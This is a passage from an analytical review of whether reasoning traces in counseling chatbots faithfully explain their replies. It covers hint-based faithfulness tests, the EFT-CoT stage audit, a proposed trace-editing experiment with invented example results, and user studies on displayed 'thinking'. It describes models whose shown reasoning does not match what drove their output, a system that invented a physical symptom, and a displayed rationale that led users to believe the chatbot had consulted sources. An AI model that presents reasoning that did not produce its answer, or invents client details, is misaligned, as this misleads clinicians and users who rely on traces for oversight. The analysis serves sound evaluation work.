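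The 21,272 outputs are strong evidence that models write down the steps they need, but weaker evidence about ordinary use, because METR had to write an unusual prompt to make the models use the clues reliably. Without that prompt, Claude 3.7 Sonnet ignored many of the clues more than 85% of the time.

The three types of clue that METR copied from Anthropic's tests were all easy enough for a model to use without writing out its reasoning. Low rates of acknowledgment on such clues are therefore weak evidence about longer reasoning. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, similarly argue that some traces that seem unfaithful in hint tests are only incomplete. The distinction is reasonable, but an incomplete trace can still mislead. If it leaves out the sister's opinion, a reader would come away with the wrong reason for the model's advice to leave the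 chat.

*The case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated* (2024) defends reasoning traces more broadly. According to Arcuschin and colleagues' summary, it argues that other methods of explaining models also struggle with faithfulness and give less detailed explanations. That is a good reason to keep reading traces, but not to accept each one as accurate.

### What this means for short replies

Writing a supportive reply may often be more like answering the easy questions than using METR's harder clues. The first few tokens can settle what kind of reply it will be. "It sounds like" usually leads to a reflection, and "Next time" to advice. If the model can choose the kind of reply from the conversation alone, it can do so without putting the real reason in its trace. Switching reasoning on had a small average effect in Huang and colleagues' emotional support test, which fits this possibility,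 although a trace could also change a reply without improving it.

None of these faithfulness studies tested supportive replies, but a developer could adapt their method of altering the trace. The same client message could be paired with a trace about shame in some trials and a trace about scheduling in others. If the model gave advice much more often after the scheduling trace, that would show that the reply depends on the trace, while equal rates would show that the choice to give advice doesn't depend on which of these two traces the model received.

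Even a large difference would show only that the trace affected the reply. It would not show whether the model inferred shame from the word "again" or from the friends already being at the restaurant, or whether it tends to mention shame whenever someone cancels plans. To find out, the developer would have to change those details in the client's message and see whether the trace changed.

Some conversational tasks do need several steps. A client who is trying to drink less might mention different amounts on different days, then ask whether they have stayed under their weekly limit. If the model can't add up the drinks without writing them down, its trace will probably contain the sum, and the client can check it.

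## What can clinicians and users learn from a counseling trace?

Counseling papers often present the trace as a way to see why a model replied as it did. In *ESCoT*, Zhang and colleagues argue that an emotional support system should not be a black box, and they conclude that their full reasoning chain "offers the most comprehensive interpretability". But they did not measure interpretability, so the chain is the most comprehensive only in the sense that it has the most parts. Their annotators only rated the replies and checked whether they matched the strategy named in the chain.

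A match between strategy and reply is useful, because a trace that names a question as the strategy when the reply gives advice would mislead anyone who read it. But a match doesn't show that the strategy led to the reply. *Modeling Multiple Support Strategies within a Single Turn for Emotional Support Conversations* calls the four parts of its trace "interpretable", although the teacher models wrote them to fit existing replies. *STRIDE-ED* has a language model assess whether the reasoning is reasonable and accurate in supporting a given reply, but a reason invented afterward could also pass that check.

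In *EmoTrace* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026), the model writes labels before each reply for the client's emotional state, its own strategy and the emotion it will express. These labels form a trace that stays in the conversation history, where a clinician could follow it from turn to turn. In tests on a dataset of support conversations with video and audio, the labels matched the dataset's own for 85% of client emotions and 64% of strategies. Mistaken labels would also stay in the history and could affect later replies.

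### EFT-CoT: an audit of every step

*EFT-CoT* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2026) has the most detailed check of a counseling trace. Its system answers single posts from people seeking help and follows emotion-focused therapy. A premise of this therapy is that the emotion a person shows, such as irritation, may cover a deeper one, such as helplessness. The system works in eight stages, each with its own instructions to a language model.

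The paper's example is a post by someone who confided painful past experiences to a girl they like. She bluntly criticized the poster, who now wants to contact her but is afraid of annoying her. The table shows each stage's output for this post and how the stage scored in an audit of 180 posts.

| Stage | Output for this post | Audit result |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Separate surface emotions from deeper ones | Anxiety and inhibition; beneath them, shame and hurt | 89.8% passed |
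| 2. Describe bodily sensations and find a metaphor | Chest tightness; like icy water during a warm date | 4.17 out of 5 |
| 3. Combine these in a first-person account | "I feel the shame of being emotionally exposed" | 4.23 out of 5 |
| 4. Judge whether the emotional response helps | Holding back protects the writer but prevents repair, so it is "maladaptive" | 99.8% passed |
| 5. Infer a core belief | "My authentic self is bad/tainted" | 98.3% passed |
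| 6. Identify an unmet need | Unconditional acceptance and safety | 4.82 out of 5 |
| 7. Offer a kinder way to see the events | Sharing took courage, and her reaction doesn't define the writer's future | 99.4% passed |
| 8. Write the reply | Instructions to mention the criticism, use the icy water and affirm the writer's courage | 5.00 out of 5 for empathy; 99.6% free of invented facts |

GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-chat judged the outputs, and no clinician took part. The judges disagreed most about stage 1, where GPT-4o failed 5 of the 180 outputs, Claude 22 and DeepSeek 28. They found almost nothing wrong elsewhere. At stage 4, the pass rate implies a single fail in 540 judgments, and all 540 empathy ratings were the maximum, so developers can't use those ratings to identify which replies need work. DeepSeek-chat also ran the stages in the paper's main experiments, so it was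 probably judging its own output, though it was the strictest judge of stage 1.

The scoring rules matter as much as the scores. The post in the example doesn't mention any bodily sensation, yet stage 2 added a tight chest and a sudden drop in body warmth. The rules for this stage reward original images that fit the person's story, and the check for invented facts exempts vivid metaphors and reasonable inferences. So the system can invent a physical symptom and still get a high score. A person who never had that symptom might rate the reply lower than the judges did.

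Stage 4 has a more useful rule, which fails any output that misses signs of self-harm or despair. But Du and colleagues had already removed extreme high-risk posts from their data, so the 99.8% pass rate is weak evidence of how the system would handle such posts.

They also tested the system with some stages removed. The average score on five measures of emotion-focused therapy fell from 4.82 to 4.03 without either stage 2 or stages 5 and 6, and to 4.27 without stage 7. This is better evidence than the audit that the stages affect the reply, because it compares replies written with and without them. However, removing stage 2 also removes the metaphor that stage 8 has to use, so a drop was almost certain. The test doesn't show whether a different metaphor or core belief would have changed the reply.

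The audit also doesn't apply to EFT-LLM, the seven-billion-parameter model that Du and colleagues built for cheaper use, because it writes no trace. They ran 67,398 posts through the eight stages, kept only the final replies, and fine-tuned the model on the posts and replies. They color-code passages in one of EFT-LLM's replies to match the stages and call these "interpretable cues". The colors show that the reply resembles the staged system's replies, but EFT-LLM may have written it without anything like those stages.

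### Why expert readers can't settle the matter

The judges' audit measures whether the steps are plausible and follow the method of emotion-focused therapy. Steps can meet both criteria without having affected the reply. If a model wrote the reply first and then filled in the other seven stages to fit it, the judges would read the same text and give the same scores.

Replacing the model judges with clinicians would improve the audit but wouldn't remove this limit. The counseling experts who rated MIThinker's thoughts could judge whether a thought described the client accurately, but they couldn't see what the reply-writing model did with it, because the text of a trace doesn't contain that information. Outside counseling, for example, *Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?* (2026) found that when models gave opposite answers to the same question, their reasoning usually stayed very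 similar. GPT-4o was the only clear exception.

*MamaReason* (2026), a study of clinical language models, distinguishes between reading a saved trace and altering it, for example by cutting it short. Counseling researchers have mostly read traces. There seems to be no published experiment that changes one judgment in a counseling or emotional support trace and counts how often the reply changes.

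The closest available evidence is Yang and colleagues' comparison of oracle thoughts with MIThinker's own. The reply writer matched the real counselor's strategy about twice as often with the oracle thoughts as with MIThinker's, so it was clearly using something in them. But it may have followed only the strategy they revealed, without using the information about the client's beliefs and feelings.

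### How to test one line of a trace

A developer could change a single line of a trace instead of swapping the whole trace as suggested earlier. Suppose the model's trace for the client who cancelled on friends contains the judgments that the client feels ashamed and "wants to be heard". The developer changes "wants to be heard" to "wants advice", leaves the conversation and the rest of the trace unchanged, and lets the model continue. If that judgment affects the response, the model should now give advice more often.

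After changing the judgment in the trace to "wants advice", the developer should cut off everything that follows and have the model generate a new strategy and reply. The trace normally goes on to name a strategy, such as reflecting the feeling, and if that line stays in, the model may base its reply on it instead of on the altered judgment. A second run with the old strategy line left in would show which line the reply follows when the two conflict.

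The test also needs two comparisons. The developer generates a second reply from the unchanged trace, because models sample words partly at random and the strategy will sometimes change even when the trace doesn't. They also generate a reply from a trace with a paraphrase, "wants someone to listen", because any edit might change the strategy, even one that keeps the meaning. All the traces stop at the same point. People who can't see the traces then label the strategy of every reply.

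Here are invented results for two models, each tested on 200 conversations in which the original trace included a statement that the client wanted to be heard. The percentages show how often the strategy differed from the first reply's.

| Change to the trace | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18% | 18% |
| "Wants someone to listen" | 20% | 21% |
| "Wants advice" | 65% | 24% |

The effect of the judgment is the difference between the last two rows:

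effect = P(strategy changes | altered judgment) − P(strategy changes | paraphrase)

For Model A, the difference is 0.65 − 0.20, or 45 percentage points. For Model B, it is 3 points, with a margin of error of roughly 8, so the judgment may have had no effect. The developer should also check which way the replies changed. If Model A switched to reassurance as often as to advice, the edit would have affected its replies, but not in the way the words suggest.

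Model B isn't necessarily the worse counselor. The client never asked for advice, and a model that disregards a false statement about the client may give a better reply. But a clinician who read "wants to be heard" in Model B's traces would be wrong to think that phrase explained the reply.

Even Model A's result would leave some uncertainty, because the 45-point effect is an average. The judgment could decide the strategy in about half of the conversations and make no difference in the others, and a clinician looking at one trace wouldn't know which kind of conversation it came from. The test also wouldn't show why the model wrote "wants to be heard". Finding that out again requires changing the client's message. *Position* (2026) describes tests of this kind, in which researchers change a factor cited as decisive in the trace and check whether the model's behavior changes accordingly. If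 the model wrote that the client wants to be heard because they haven't asked for advice, the developer can add "What should I do?" to the message and see whether the judgment and the reply both change.

### What a separate reply writer guarantees

Using a separate model to write the reply, as with MIThinker, guarantees that the thought came first and that the second model received it as input, but not that the second model used it. The probability of reply y given conversation x and thought z, p(y | x, z), could be the same for every z, because the second model also receives the whole conversation and can choose a strategy from that alone. Withholding the conversation would force it to rely on the thought, but it would then have only the thought's account of what the client said.

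Models can also be bad at using a description of someone's state of mind to work out how a dialogue continues. *DialToM* (Yadav, Achananuparp and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models on counseling, emotional support and persuasion dialogues. Given a dialogue, most models identified the person's beliefs, emotions and trust at least 80% of the time. When given only a correct description of that state of mind and asked which of four continuations fit it, most scored near or below the 25% expected from guessing. A human expert got every item right in a small sample.

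Gemini 3 Pro was the exception, at about 83%. When the weaker models received its reasoning, their scores rose by up to 76 points, so they could use a thought that said what should happen next. The test is artificial because a real reply writer also sees the conversation. Still, it suggests that an accurate line such as "the client feels ashamed" may have little effect by itself, and that a thought is more likely to influence the reply if it also says what the supporter should do.

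If the model that writes the reply is itself a reasoning model, it may write a second trace before it replies, and a clinician who sees only the first model's thought would miss that trace.

### Thinking that had nothing to do with the reply

A chatbot's displayed thinking may affect users even if its reply doesn't depend on that thinking. *Watching AI Think* (Cox, Martin-Lise and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 234 people in the United States. Each participant told a chatbot about a habit they wanted to improve and a situation that had caused difficult feelings, and got one suggestion for each.

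The researchers randomly assigned participants to three groups. Before the suggestion, one group saw emotionally supportive thinking for five seconds, such as a statement that the chatbot aimed to provide a safe environment and validate the user's feelings. Another saw thinking about expertise, such as an aim to rely on evidence-based strategies. The third saw no thinking. GPT-4o wrote all the text, but the prompt for the suggestion was the same in every group, so the displayed thinking did not affect the suggestion.

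| Average rating | Supportive thinking | Expert thinking | No thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived empathy (0–100) | 55.6 | 52.2 | 45.8 |
| Understanding and trust (0–100) | 65.4 | 71.6 | 61.7 |
| Warmth (1–7) | 4.7 | 4.2 | 4.0 |
| Competence (1–7) | 5.3 | 5.6 | 5.2 |

Compared with no thinking, supportive thinking significantly raised perceived empathy and warmth, and expert thinking raised understanding and trust. The differences in competence and in how much people wanted to use the chatbot again were not significant. The kind of problem didn't change these effects.

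Some of the benefit may have come from the five-second pause, which the group shown no thinking didn't have. Several participants took the pause as a sign that the chatbot was considering their situation carefully. The wording evidently mattered too, because the pause can't explain why supportive thinking scored higher than expert thinking on emotional responsiveness, one of the two parts of the empathy scale.

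The participants' comments show how such a display can mislead. One person wrote that the thoughts "affirmed that its information was based on what it considered reliable sources". The chatbot had consulted no sources and had only followed an instruction to write a statement about expertise. Another participant wrote that they barely ate on most days because they didn't like eating. The chatbot mentioned "expert-backed strategies" in its thinking and suggested setting alarms for meals and eating small portions. A clinician would probably want to know more about the eating before suggesting anything.

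Displaying the thinking could also backfire. Some participants found the supportive thinking patronizing or fake. Others were disappointed because the thinking had led them to expect a more personal answer than the short suggestion they got.

Schmidmaier, Rupp and Mayer (2025), in *Using a Secondary Channel to Display the Internal Empathic Resonance*, found a similar effect in longer conversations. 188 people talked with a chatbot for about ten minutes about a difficult situation with someone else. Before each reply, GPT-4o mini wrote an "inner thought" of up to six words, such as "Longing for connection is painful." It did this for everyone, but only half of the participants saw the thoughts. Those who saw them gave a median rating of 74.0 out of 100 for perceived empathy, compared with 64.5 in the other half. The effect size was small, and the participants who saw the thoughts didn't write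 significantly more or talk for longer.

Schmidmaier and colleagues' chatbot wrote the thought and the reply in one output, so the thought could have influenced the reply. Any such influence would have been the same whether or not users saw the thought, so the higher rating came from seeing it. Displayed thinking raised perceived empathy by about ten points in both studies, although the other study's chatbot didn't have the thought in its context when it replied. Developers therefore can't judge from users' impressions whether a thought influenced the reply.

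Schmidmaier and colleagues warn that users may overestimate such a system's emotional intelligence, and they recommend language that doesn't claim actual emotions. But their own prompt told the model to write in the first person and gave "That makes me sad" as an example. They excluded people whose mental-health condition was uncontrolled and seriously affected their daily life, so the study doesn't show how someone in a crisis would respond to a chatbot that appears to feel sad for them.

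### Reading traces in supervision

A clinician who supervises a counseling chatbot can check a trace's description of the client against the transcript without assuming that the trace explains the reply. If the trace mentions a tight chest and the client never did, that detail is made up. If the client said that everyone would be better off without them and the trace covers only their sleep, the clinician should check whether the reply missed the risk as well.

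Bad signs in a trace deserve more weight than good ones. Prejudice that appears only in the reasoning, as in the stigma study by Sankar and colleagues, is a reason to examine the model's other replies more closely. A thoughtful trace doesn't justify less scrutiny, because the reasoning shown may not be what produced the reply, and a well-written case for a bad reply can make it harder to question. One precaution is to judge the reply before reading the trace.

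Traces also take time to read. If they were as long as those in PsyLLM's training data, the traces for 20 replies would total roughly 24,000 words. Few clinicians could read that much every day. Clinicians could instead read the traces for a random sample of replies and for any that seem wrong or involve risk.

Du and colleagues suggest using their intermediate steps to teach trainee counselors. This may be a better use than explaining the model with them, because a worked example can be instructive even if the model's reply didn't depend on it. An instructor would still have to correct mistakes such as the invented chest tightness, because the audit by model judges doesn't replace that review.

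### When the client reads the trace

A trace often contains guesses that a counselor would keep private. The person who wrote about the girl they liked could open the reasoning and read that their coping is "maladaptive" and that they believe their authentic self is "bad/tainted". That belief is an inference made in Stage 5 from a few sentences, but someone already ashamed of their past might take it as a finding.

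The client who cancelled on friends could have a similar experience. Suppose social anxiety appears in the trace as a possible explanation and is then dropped for lack of information. The reply contains a gentle question and nothing harmful. But the client has seen the words "social anxiety" and may remember them longer than the question. Careful reasoning makes this more likely, because a trace that covers several explanations will include some that are wrong.

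Hiding the trace from clients while letting clinicians read it would avoid this. Some developers may prefer to show clients friendlier text written for display, but the experiment by Cox and colleagues shows the risk. If the text didn't help produce the reply, calling it "thinking" gives clients a false reason to trust the chatbot.

When a guess matters to the conversation, the model can put it in the reply as a question. If it asks, "I wonder if part of you felt ashamed about cancelling. Is that right, or was it something else?", the client can see what the model has inferred and correct it. The model can then use the correction in its next reply.
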